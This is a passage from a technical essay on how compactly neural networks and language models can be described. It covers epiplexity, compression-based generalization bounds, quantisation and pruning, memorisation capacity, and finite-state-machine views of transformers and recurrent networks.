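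Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call this reasoning heuristic because the message encodes only labels, not weights, but they prove a version of it. Training a network on each of many fresh draws of the labels, with the images fixed, produces a distribution over networks. A code based on that distribution gives common networks short descriptions. Under one condition, the area above the final loss is, on average, at least as large as the length of the network's description in this code.

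The condition is that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as an observer who knew the weights and the full training procedure could. It fails if the network fits the labels badly, or memorises them so thoroughly that the weights almost identify them. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly. For three of their 99 networks for a harder image set, all of which fitted the labels badly, the supposed description length was negative. The theorem also doesn't provide a usable file, because nobody can write down the distribution the code depends on.

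### Structure and noise

Finzi and colleagues combine the two-part message with a time limit. They look for the program P that runs within T steps and gives the shortest total message for the data X:

MDL_T(X) = min_P { ℓ(P) + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] } = S_T(X) + H_T(X).

The length of the winning program, S_T, is the data's epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"). It measures the structure that an observer with this much computing power can learn. The time-bounded entropy, H_T, is the number of remaining bits, which look like noise to that observer.

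Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, and a repeating sequence has little of either. A pseudorandom generator shows why the time limit matters. Suppose it expands a 1,000-bit seed into a million bits that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. A short program can produce the million bits, but an observer who can't break the generator has to treat nearly all of them as noise. Finzi and colleagues prove this for secure generators, which cryptographers believe exist but have not proved to.

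To estimate epiplexity, they train networks of several sizes on different amounts of data, within a fixed computing budget, and keep the one that gives the shortest total message. The simpler way to measure the network's share of that message is to take the area between the loss curve and the final loss. They consider this estimate crude because the difference between two upper bounds may not be an upper bound, and the implied program may not finish within the time limit.

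A stricter method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on text generated by a "teacher" network. The number of bits needed at each step is roughly how much the teacher's predictions differ from the student's. When they agree, very few bits are needed, because the receiver can generate much the same text using random numbers shared with the sender. This produces an actual code for the student, with a known running time. But the student is a new network, so the code describes a network comparable to the original, not the original itself. The cruder estimate is usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

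One set of experiments used two-colour cellular automata, whose rules each take just eight bits to state. The network saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 makes regular patterns, and the network learned it quickly, which gave low values for both structure and noise. Under rule 30 the loss never improved, so the data counted as all noise. Under rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, which indicated a lot of structure. A network with limited computing power can therefore have a lot to learn from data even when the rule that generates the data is short.

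With more computing power, the description can become shorter again. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted rule 54's final row directly with one that worked step by step through the rows in between. With small compute budgets, the direct network gave the shorter message, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, presumably as it learned more of the moving patterns and their collisions. Past a threshold, the step-by-step network gave the shorter message, and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the network had learned the short rule. The researchers think such a drop is unlikely for natural data at realistic compute budgets.

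They also measured natural data, with a limit of 6 × 10^18 operations and networks of up to 160 million weights. Web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. More than 99 per cent of the information in the images was noise, such as the exact values of pixels. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the information.

For larger datasets they relied on scaling laws, the formulas for how error falls with more data. If computing power is plentiful, the avoidable part of the loss after D tokens is about (D/D₀)^(−β), where D₀ and β depend on the kind of data. The area above the final loss after n tokens is then

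S ≈ ∫₀ⁿ (D/D₀)^(−β) dD − n(n/D₀)^(−β) = [β/(1 − β)] · D₀^β · n^(1−β).

If β were 0.3, doubling the data would increase the structure by about 62 per cent. On this estimate, the best model keeps getting longer as the data grow, but more slowly. Finzi and colleagues prove a much weaker result, that under standard cryptographic assumptions the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length.

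Epiplexity measures the length of a good model but not what the model contains. In *Compositional Objectives* (2026), Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian construct two sets of activations that score the same on an approximation to epiplexity. A simple classifier gets every answer right on one set and does no better than chance on the other.

### Explaining training instead of its product

A training program would be more informative if a theory could predict some of its results without running it. Simon and colleagues expect such a theory, but they don't want one that describes every weight, which they compare to a map as large as the world. Lillicrap and Kording also favour studying learning rules over finished networks. The architecture, data, objective and update rule are all explicit, so researchers know exactly which equations govern training, whereas in many complex systems they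 have to infer them.

One regularity they cite involves sharpness, the curvature of the loss in its most steeply curved direction. When a program computes each update from the whole dataset, sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there. With a step size of 0.01, that is 200. Part of the reason can be seen near the bottom of a bowl with curvature a, where each step moves a weight at distance w from the lowest point to (1 − ηa)w. If a is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the lowest point and leaves the weight farther from it than before. In real networks the loss is not a perfect bowl, and the oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions. The prediction depends only on the step size and holds for many networks that do quite different things.

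That generality also makes the approach less useful for understanding a particular network. The odd-or-even networks of He and colleagues all compute the same function, but the number of units that carry the answer varies between networks. A theory of training might predict how often each number occurs, but researchers would still need to look inside a given network, or repeat its training run exactly, to find out which number it has.

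The theory could describe individual networks more fully wherever different training runs lead to the same result. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. They also cite evidence that activations become more alike across networks as performance improves, but acknowledge that this depends on how researchers measure similarity.

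They hope the theory will explain why networks' internal mechanisms arise, as evolution does in biology. But biologists did not need the theory of evolution to find out how a particular organ works. William Harvey established through dissection and experiments on animals that blood circulates, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory.

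## How many bits does a trained network need?

A training recipe can be short because whoever uses it has to do most of the work of computing the weights. A ready-to-run file contains the finished weights, so its size depends on how much those weights can be compressed. There are theoretical reasons to expect some compression, and engineers have measured how much they can achieve.

The theoretical case starts with language models' ability to predict text that was not in their training data. A network that had merely stored its data could not do that. The smaller Olmo 3 also has only about a fiftieth of a bit of weights for each token of pretraining text, far too little to store the text word for word. The weights must therefore hold regularities, which usually take fewer bits to state than the data they describe.

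### A guarantee that depends on file size

Suppose a network fits into a file of C bits and we know how often it is wrong on n training examples. The finite-hypothesis bound limits how often it will be wrong on new examples from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

For a file of 10^8 bits (12.5 megabytes), a billion training examples and δ = 0.05, C ln 2 is about 69.3 million and ln(1/δ) is about 3. Their sum divided by two billion is 0.0347, and the square root of that is about 0.19. If the network gets 10 per cent of the training examples wrong, it gets at most about 29 per cent of new ones wrong, unless the training sample was misleading in a way that happens at most one time in twenty.

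The proof works by counting. For a single network chosen in advance, the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). But training uses the data to choose the network, so the bound has to hold for every network that could be chosen. There are 2^C files of C bits, so the chance that the training error understates the true error by more than t for any of them is at most 2^C · e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version for files of different lengths, which adds about 2 log₂ C bits, or only 53 bits for the file in the example. Both versions require fixing the description language before looking at the data.

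The bound also works in only one direction. A small file with a low training error must predict well, but good predictions are only a reason to look for a small file, not proof that one exists. The network may, for instance, carry unused units, which lengthen the description without affecting the output.

### What the bounds prove about language models

For an uncompressed 7-billion-weight model, which takes up 14 gigabytes, and a billion examples, the formula's added term is 6.2. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, or what researchers call vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first language-model bounds that beat random guessing, using a model trained to be compressible from the start.

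They used GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. A program generates random starting weights θ₀ from a seed, and training can then change them only in a restricted way:

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw).

Here w is a short list of learned numbers, and P is a fixed random matrix that maps them to a longer list. The LoRA step turns the longer list into pairs of thin matrices and multiplies each pair to get the change to one of the model's large matrices. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, while two thin matrices of width 4 have 6,144 in total. The receiver can regenerate θ₀ and P from the seed, so the file only needs to contain w and a few settings. The longest w in the main search had 200,000 numbers, each rounded to one of at most 17 values, so the file is about 100 kilobytes. At 16 bits a weight, the ordinary model takes up 248 megabytes, over 2,400 times as much.

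The formula needs a loss with an upper limit, but a loss in bits has none, because a network can give the correct token a probability as close to zero as it likes. To fix this, Lotfi and colleagues mix a little random guessing into every prediction:

p = (1 − α)p_θ + α/V,

where V is the number of possible tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, so with α = 0.01 the loss can never exceed about 22 bits. The square root in the formula is then multiplied by the width of the range of possible losses.

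The resulting guarantee, the first proof that a language model generalises, was a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. On unseen text, the compressed model's loss was 10.53, while the same design trained normally had a loss of 4.35. The compressed model therefore gave the correct token, on a geometric average, about 1/72 of the probability that the normally trained model did. It wrote mostly common words in no grammatical order, so it was not useful in practice.

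That bound treats each document as one example, because the tokens within a document depend on one another. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead. The loss on each token may be above or below its expected value given the preceding context, and these differences tend to cancel over a long text even though the tokens are not independent. With 1.2 trillion tokens as n, the formula allows much larger files. They applied it to public LLaMA models that other researchers had quantised by rounding each weight to one of a few possible values. For the 7-billion-weight LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight, the bound on the loss was 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing.

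This guarantee covers only the contexts in the training text, with the next token sampled again. Still, the next token in these contexts is often uncertain enough that a model couldn't do well just by memorizing the one that appeared in training.

The guarantee is also weaker evidence of compressibility than it seems, because with enough data a model can get an informative bound without any compression. When n is 1.2 trillion, the first formula adds only 0.18 to the share of wrong tokens even for the full 14 gigabytes. The bounds show that these networks are small compared with their training text, but not whether they are large compared with what they have learned.

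A Markov chain of order k is a table that records how often each token followed each run of k tokens. When the table and GPT-2 both used one previous token, the table had a slightly better bound, 10.5 bits against 11.1. With two, the table's bound rose to 15.3 and GPT-2's fell to 9.0. With four, they were 22.4 and 7.9. The table needs a separate entry for every run of tokens it records, while the network uses the same weights for all of them, so for longer contexts the network is a more compact description than the table.

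For the LLaMA models, the guarantees get worse as the networks grow. The bound for the 70-billion-weight LLaMA2 at 2 bits per weight is above 6, because the data stay the same while the file gets ten times larger. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied models whose training data grow in proportion to their size, commonly at about 20 tokens per weight. At 4 bits per weight, the file then contains a fifth of a bit per token, and the first formula would add 0.26 to the error at every model size. Their bound also depends on how much the loss varies between tokens and how much harm the rounding does. Both shrink with size, so the guarantee for the Pythia family of open models gets tighter as the models grow. They also estimate that the information in the weights grows more slowly than the number of weights.

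### Simple functions take up more room

None of this explains why training should end at a compressible network. If we could search for the shortest network that fits the data, the counting argument would bound its error on new data. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2026) proves this for data that come from a short program. Suppose we pick n whole numbers between 1 and N and label each one as prime or not. A few lines of code can test whether a number is prime, and that code can be converted into a network whose weights are repetitive enough to compress well. The shortest network that gets every label right must therefore be short too, and its error on a new number is at most proportional to (ln N)/n.

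Always answering "not prime" for numbers up to N is wrong only about once in ln N times, so the result becomes interesting when the number of labelled examples, n, is well above (ln N)². For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430. A few thousand examples might be enough for the shortest network that fits them to identify primes without being given a definition, depending on a constant that the theorem leaves open.

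Ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest network, but it may still tend towards simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. A single unit with two inputs, each on (1) or off (0), shows where this could come from. Suppose its two weights and its threshold term can each be −1, 0 or 1, and it switches on when the weighted sum of its inputs plus the threshold term is above zero. There are 27 settings and 16 possible functions of two such inputs. Twelve settings give a unit that is always off, and four give one that is always on. Only one gives a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, and none gives a unit that switches on only when exactly one input is on. A randomly chosen setting gives a constant function 59 per cent of the time, although only two of the 16 functions are constant.

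Chatterjee and Sudijono cite several studies that found the same tendency in randomly initialised networks, including transformers, the design behind language models. Other studies found it in trained networks. But a preference for simple functions is of limited help when the data are complicated, and a language model that had learned only simple patterns would predict text badly.

If a share s of the weight settings produces a function, we can give that function a code of −log₂ s bits, so "always off" takes 1.2 bits and "both inputs on" takes 4.8. A function is simple in this sense if many settings produce it.

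Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, extends this idea to weights that vary continuously. Instead of counting settings, it measures the volume V(ε) of weight settings whose error is within ε of the best. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number that matters much less. Each time we halve the permitted error, we need about λ more bits to locate the good settings.

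With two weights a and b and an error of a² + b², the good settings fill a circle of area πε, so λ is 1. If b has no effect and the error is just a², they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. In general, d weights that all matter independently give λ = d/2, so 2λ is a rough count of the weights the network effectively uses. The count can drop even when every weight can affect the error. If the error is a²b², for example, λ is still ½ because the error is zero whenever either weight is zero.

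Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to the two-part message of MDL. They prove that some code can describe a model and n data points with an excess of only

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded remainder

over the best possible code for the data. The classical version of this result has d/2 in place of λ. For 7 billion weights and 5.9 trillion tokens, its leading term would be about 21 bits per weight, which is more than the weights take up uncompressed. The formula can only help if λ is far below d/2.

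The theorem assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights describes their source perfectly, neither of which is true of text. The remainder doesn't grow with n, but it could be very large for a big network. Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so researchers estimate a local version, the local learning coefficient, by taking many small random steps around the trained weights and measuring how much the loss rises.

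To test these estimates, Urdshals and colleagues compressed Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights at many points in training. They increased the compression until the loss had risen by a fixed amount, then compared the level of compression with the estimated coefficient. Models with larger coefficients could be compressed less. For quantisation, the relationship between the coefficient and the number of bits was linear over much of training. This supports using the coefficient to rank networks by complexity. It is weaker evidence that the coefficient measures the number of bits a network needs, partly because many quantities change together during training.

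They also cite a result on fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a new task. For a language model with 335 million weights, adjusting 200 numbers reached 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on one task. The change from one trained model to another can evidently have a very short description, but only for a reader who already has the first model.

### Recoding, rounding and pruning weights

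Lossless coding preserves every weight exactly. In the usual 16-bit format, one bit gives the weight's sign, eight give the largest power of two that doesn't exceed its size, and seven give the remaining digits. Eight bits can distinguish 256 powers of two, but the weights in a layer cluster around zero in roughly a bell curve, so only a few powers are common. For an exact bell curve, an efficient code needs about 2.5 bits for the power instead of eight. The sign and remaining digits are close to random, so they still need about eight bits, for a total of about 10.5. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025) used a code of this kind in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* and got about 11 bits per weight, with outputs identical to the original network's. That would shrink 14 gigabytes of weights to about 9.6.

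Quantisation gives up exactness and saves much more. At 4 bits per weight, each weight can take one of 16 values within its group. Simple rounding treats every weight separately, but better methods look at what the rounding does to the layer's output. QuIP, the approach behind the compressed LLaMA models, chooses rounded weights Ŵ to minimise the average of

‖(Ŵ − W)x‖²

over typical inputs x. If two inputs usually have the same value, for example, it can round one weight up and the other down, and the two errors cancel. Before rounding, it also multiplies the weights by random rotation matrices, which spread any unusually large weight over many others.

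The bounds of Lotfi and colleagues can be used to estimate how much accuracy a model loses at 2 bits. For LLaMA2-7B, the upper bound on how often the model's first choice of token is wrong is 47.6 per cent, and it is almost the same at 2 bits and at 4. The bound includes a penalty for file size, which is about 2.6 percentage points higher for the 4-bit model because its file is twice as large. The 2-bit model must therefore make wrong first choices about 2.5 percentage points more often. This loss is noticeable, but the 2-bit model is still far from producing the gibberish seen in the 2023 experiment.

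Another experiment in the same paper tested what a model loses first as rounding becomes coarser. One copy of GPT-2 learned number sequences generated by short arithmetic formulas, and another learned random sequences of the same numbers. The copy trained on random sequences lost them much faster than the other copy lost the structured ones. If models trained on language behave the same way, arbitrary facts like Lillicrap and Kording's balloon song should disappear before grammar does. An average score could hide the loss of these facts, because most tokens don't depend on any particular rare fact.

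Pruning sets weights to zero. The simplest method removes the smallest weights, and better methods adjust the remaining ones to compensate. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed at least half the weights from models with up to 175 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Removing half the weights shrinks the file by less than half, because the file must also record which weights remain. If their positions follow no pattern, this record takes one bit per original weight. A 16-bit model therefore shrinks to 9 bits per original weight, and a 4-bit model shrinks only to 3.

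Models that have trained for longer are harder to quantise. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that rounding after training does more harm as the amount of training data increases, and that past some point more data can make the quantised model worse. This is probably because a longer-trained model stores more information in each weight, so rounding loses more of it.

The rough formula from the work on epiplexity, in which learnable structure grows as n^(1−β) with n tokens, supports the same conclusion. If β is 0.3, ten times the data means about five times the structure. Each weight then has to hold about five times as much if the model stays the same size, but only half as much if the model also has ten times as many weights. This would explain why rounding harms larger models less when their data grow in proportion, and why it does more harm after longer training. The smaller Olmo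 3 was trained on over 800 tokens per weight, more than 40 times the usual ratio, so it may have less spare capacity than the models in many older quantisation studies.

### How much a weight can hold

Nobody knows how many bits of information a page of text contains, so text is poorly suited to measuring how much a network can store. Two studies instead used synthetic data with a known information content.

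Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated biographies of imaginary people. A program picked each person's birthplace, university, employer and other details at random from fixed lists. Choosing one of 200 cities takes 7.6 bits, so the researchers could add up the information in the whole collection. They trained models of different sizes on the biographies and calculated how many bits each had learned. A model trained on each fact about 1,000 times could store about 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, the capacity was closer to 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights to 8 bits left the capacity almost unchanged.

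Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained models on sequences of random tokens. These sequences have no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The researchers measured how many fewer bits it took to encode the sequences with the trained model's help. The savings rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, which the researchers take to be the model's capacity.

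The two figures probably differ because the studies counted different things. To answer a question about a biography, a model has to connect a name with the right detail. It also has to learn how the sentences work, which the count leaves out. With random sequences, the model has nothing else to learn, and the count includes any improvement in the probability it gives a token, even if it couldn't recite the sequence. Each figure depends on the training procedure, so neither is a fixed property of a weight.

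At 3.6 bits per weight, a 7-billion-weight model could hold about 3.2 gigabytes of arbitrary data. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold at most 1.75 gigabytes, because a file can't hold more information than its length. Compressing a model filled with random data from 3.6 bits per weight to 2 would therefore lose some of that data.

A model trained on text could hold far less information than this limit allows. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise individual training texts until they run out of capacity, then memorise less about each one as they begin to generalise. A capacity of 3.6 bits per weight comes to about 0.004 bits per token when spread over Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. But general patterns, facts that appear in many texts and other information may still fill the capacity, and neither study measures how much of it they use.

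### Compression of activations

Training also compresses activations, in a different sense. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) describe pretraining in *Learning Is Forgetting* as lossy compression, like saving music in a format that drops sounds people can't hear. They ask how many bits a network's activations carry about the preceding text and how many about the following text. An ideal compression would keep only the details of the preceding text that help predict the following text.

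To estimate these quantities, they scale each activation vector to the same length and record which of a set of random directions it lies closest to, giving some weight to other nearby directions. They then compare how spread out the recorded directions are overall with their spread for a particular token or short run of tokens. For example, if the activations for "dog" always point in much the same direction, they carry a lot of information about that word.

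In the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, information about both the earlier and the later text rose at first. The model then began to discard details of the earlier text, and the two quantities became nearly equal. The 32-billion-weight model did the same. The 1-billion-weight model completed the first phase but drifted away from the ideal afterward. Across 47 open models, the ratio of the two quantities correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks.

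Conklin and colleagues call the larger models close to optimal, but they compare them with a simplified limit that even an ideal compression might not reach. Their estimates come from 10,000 samples of web text and are meant for comparing models, not for giving a true number of bits. The estimates also don't measure how much storage the weights need. A network that judges whether White is winning a chess game could reduce each position to a single bit of output and still need gigabytes of weights to compute it. The study does support the idea that activations discard much of the information in their input, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to summarise them.

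### How small a usable copy gets

For a large language model stored at 16 bits per weight, lossless coding shrinks the file by a factor of about 1.5. Rounding to 4 bits shrinks it by a factor of four, often with little loss, and rounding to 2 bits by a factor of eight, with an easily measured loss. Finzi and colleagues (2025) note that the earlier bounds needed compression by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades the model. It is therefore well established that a model can be made a few times smaller, but not that it can be made hundreds of times smaller.

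These figures reflect current methods, and a better method might find regularities in the weights that rounding and pruning miss. But the capacity studies make it plausible that networks use several bits per weight, at least after long training.

Even the 2-bit copy of a 7-billion-weight model would fill about 580,000 pages at 24,000 bits a page, and it would be harder to read than the original. The best compressed files look random, because a better program could use any visible pattern to make the file shorter. Compression methods often mix the network's parts together as well. QuIP's rotations, for example, mix each weight with many others before rounding. In the 100-kilobyte GPT-2, each number in w changes weights in every attention layer at once, so a person could memorize the whole list without knowing what any entry does.

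## Is a language model a finite-state machine?

Rounding and pruning produce smaller files that nobody can read. A small finite-state machine is easier to read because a person can draw it as a few circles joined by arrows and trace an input through them. Every language model that runs on a real computer has an exact equivalent finite-state machine, but it is usually far too large to write down. Researchers who look for smaller machines inside networks have to check that their methods did not create what they find.

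### States and transitions

The standard form of finite-state machine is the deterministic finite automaton. It has an alphabet Σ of input symbols, a finite set S of states, a starting state s₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts it if it ends in a state in F. The strings it accepts make up its language, and a language is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it.

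For the odd-or-even task of He and colleagues, the states are "even" and "odd", the automaton starts in "even", and it accepts in "odd". It has four transitions:

δ(even, 0) = even, δ(even, 1) = odd, δ(odd, 0) = odd, δ(odd, 1) = even.

On the string 1101, the machine moves to odd, even, even and odd, so it accepts the string. Seven bits describe the whole machine to a reader who knows the format: one for each of the four transitions, one for each of the two states to show whether it accepts, and one for the starting state.

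In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled brain cells as units that are either on or off. Stephen Kleene showed in the 1950s that networks of such units recognise exactly the regular languages. Marvin Minsky explained in his 1967 textbook how to turn any automaton into a network. One way is to use a unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. In the parity network, for instance, one of the four units switches on only when the count so far is even and the next symbol is 1.

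Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1995 that a recurrent network of fixed size can do much more if its activations are numbers with unlimited digits. It can then carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. The trick is to store a whole stack of bits in one number s. To put a bit b on top of the stack, the network computes

s → s/4 + (2b + 1)/4.

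Pushing a 1 onto an empty stack (s = 0) gives s = 0.75, and then pushing a 0 gives s = 0.4375. The top bit is 1 whenever s is above a half. To remove it, the network multiplies s by four, then subtracts 3 if the bit is 1 or subtracts 1 if it is 0. Two such stacks can simulate an unlimited tape, but each new bit takes two more binary digits of s, so a 16-bit number can hold only eight stack bits.

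On real hardware, a recurrent network is a finite automaton because its activations have finite precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a network with D activations of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. For 64 activations of 16 bits, this upper bound is about 10^308. Classifying a network as a finite-state machine rules out unlimited memory but gives almost no information about whether the network has a short description.

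### Every context is a state

Most language models today are transformers, which use all the preceding text instead of passing a single list of numbers from one token to the next. They still have finitely many states, because they accept only a limited number of tokens at a time.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy explained this with a toy model, in a post that the Chinese technology site 51CTO republished. The model has two tokens, 0 and 1, and predicts the next one from the last three. Given 010, it might assign a probability of 20 per cent to 0 and 80 per cent to 1. If the next token is 1, the model adds it to the end and drops the oldest token, so the context becomes 101. The model is a finite Markov chain because it has eight possible contexts, each with two possible next contexts and a probability for each.

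Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove the same for any model with T possible tokens and a context of at most K tokens. They trained a toy model like Karpathy's but also counted contexts of one or two tokens as states, for a total of 14. Only two states can follow each state, so 28 of the 196 transition probabilities are above zero.

For a real model the table is enormous. GPT-2 small has 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024, according to the settings in Karpathy's *minGPT*. The number of full-length contexts is

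50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4814.

GPT-2 small's weights take up 248 megabytes, or about 2 × 10^9 bits. Even a table with one bit per context would be more than 10^4800 times larger, so the network is by far the shorter description. Zekri and colleagues put the number of non-zero transitions for GPT-3, a larger successor, at about 10^9632. GPT-3 was trained on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so almost none of the contexts in its table occurred in training.

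Most of these contexts are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) estimates that the number of plausible ones is closer to T · b^(K−1), where b is the number of tokens that could sensibly come next. Even with only two plausible next tokens at each step, GPT-2 would still have about 10^313 contexts.

The Markov chain moves between states by adding the new token and dropping the oldest, and this rule is the same for every model with the same tokens and context length. Everything the model learned is therefore in the probabilities attached to each state. The chain reproduces the model's behaviour exactly, but it is not compact and does not explain where those probabilities come from.

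A finite-state description might still provide a summary. Zekri and colleagues prove that if the model keeps generating text, the probability that it is in each context settles towards a fixed value that does not depend on the prompt. How soon this happens depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Their toy model needed about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 at 2, but had not settled after a million steps at 0.2.

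Their general guarantee is that after n steps the remaining difference is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1),

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full context to any other in K steps. The probabilities of reaching GPT-2's 10^4814 contexts add up to 1, so ε can't exceed 10^−4814. The guarantee therefore means nothing until the model has written more than 10^4814 tokens. And because the fixed values don't depend on the prompt, they could not tell us how the model answers a question.

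### Merging states

A table with one entry per context may contain a lot of duplication. After reading a string of ones and zeros, a parity checker needs to know only whether the number of ones was odd, so it can treat 0110 and 11 as the same state. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, says exactly how far such merging can go. Two strings u and v are equivalent for a language L if, for every continuation w,

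uw is in L exactly when vw is in L.

The smallest deterministic automaton for L has one state for each group of equivalent strings. If there are infinitely many groups, no finite automaton accepts L.

Parity has two groups, but some languages with short descriptions have many more. One example is the language of binary strings whose nth symbol from the end is 1. For n = 3, the strings 010 and 011 differ in their last symbol. After two more symbols, that symbol is third from the end, and the automaton must accept one string and reject the other, so it needs a different state for each. The same argument applies to any two different strings of n symbols, so the smallest automaton has 2^n states. For n = 30 that is more than a billion, even though "the 30th symbol from the end is 1" describes the language completely.

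A limited context can cause the same problem. Suppose a model reports the parity of only the last 1,024 binary symbols. When a new symbol arrives, the oldest one drops out, and the new parity depends on both symbols. The equivalent automaton therefore has to remember all 1,024 symbols, which takes 2^1,024 states, whereas tracking the parity of the whole string takes two.

A language model outputs probabilities, so two contexts belong to the same state only if they lead to the same probabilities now and after every possible continuation. An exact match is rare, but we could allow small differences. Two articles that differ by one comma will usually get almost the same predictions. However, if the text continues with a request to quote the article exactly, a good model has to respond differently to each.

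Suppose a language model can copy a list of 100 random tokens when asked. Each possible list calls for a different continuation, so no two lists can share a state in a finite-state machine that matches the model. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the machine would need at least 50,257^100 states, or about 10^470.

Nested structure also increases the number of states an automaton needs. An automaton that checks two kinds of bracket nested up to 20 deep needs a separate state for every possible sequence of open brackets, about 2.1 million in all. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) studies a broader class of grammars with limited nesting, whose equivalent automata grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar. A deep transformer avoids this growth by working through the grammar one level at a time.

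Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the gap can be even larger for fixed-precision transformers in which each attention head attends to a single position. Some languages that a small transformer of this kind can recognise require a doubly exponentially larger automaton.

A simplified version of the construction shows why. Suppose a text contains a row of 2^N numbered cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, followed by a second row that must have the same contents. For each cell in the second row, the transformer can use attention to find the cell with the same number in the first row, which only requires comparing N-bit numbers. An automaton reads from left to right and can't look back, so it needs a different state for every possible first row. With N = 10, there are 1,024 cells and about 10^308 possible rows.

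This result also limits the summaries we can hope for. Under standard complexity assumptions, even deciding whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any string at all takes at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. A trained network may be much easier to check, but no general procedure is quick for every such transformer.

Conversely, finite automata can recognise some languages that the transformers studied by Bergsträßer and colleagues cannot. A two-state automaton can tell whether a string of a's has even length, however long the string is. A recurrent network with fixed precision can also do this, but none of these transformers can.

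### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

The finite-state machine exactly equivalent to a network is far too big to serve as a compact description. But if a network is trained on a regular language, its activations might fall into a few groups that act as the states of a small finite-state machine. If so, the small machine would compactly describe the network's behaviour and be a good start on explaining it.

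Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for such groups in networks trained to classify strings. Each activation in these networks lies between 0 and 1, so a program can divide its range into a few intervals. Each combination of intervals, one per unit, is a cell, so three units with two intervals each give eight cells. The program runs the network on many strings, treats each cell the network enters as a state, and records which symbols move the network from one cell to another. It then merges equivalent states.

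The resulting automaton depends on how finely the program divides the range. Omlin and Giles acknowledge that their method can extract different automata from the same network, so they needed a rule for choosing among them.

Kolen (1993) had already raised a more basic objection in *Fool's Gold*, arguing that extraction methods can return an automaton the network doesn't implement. First, dividing continuous activations into discrete cells can create states that exist only in the observer's measurements. Second, if small differences in activations grow over time, two activations in the same cell may lead to completely different behaviour.

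A system with one activation x between 0 and 1 shows how both the number of states and the apparent randomness can depend on how an observer divides the range. At each step, x doubles and loses its whole-number part. An observer who records only whether x is below a half will usually see something like coin tosses, and will report a machine that switches randomly between two states. An observer who divides the range into four parts will report four states, and one who divides it into 1,024 will report 1,024. The rule is the same in every case and contains no randomness. Starting points of 0.2000 and 0.2001 are about 0.41 apart after 12 steps, so knowing which part of the range x is in does not tell us what happens next.

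Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, relied more on the network's outputs. They built on L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying whether particular strings belong to the language and whether its current guess at the automaton is correct. For parity, the network would reject the empty string and accept 1, so L* would assign them different states. It would then find that 11 behaves like the empty string and 10 like 1, which completes the two-state machine.

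A program can test a network on individual strings, but this doesn't establish whether an entire automaton is correct. *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (Zhang, Wei and Sun, 2024) explains that the 2018 method therefore builds a second automaton by dividing the network's activations into groups, and compares it with the one L* has proposed. When the two automata disagree on a string, the program runs the network on that string. If the proposed automaton was wrong, L* corrects it, and if the grouping was too coarse, the program splits the group responsible.

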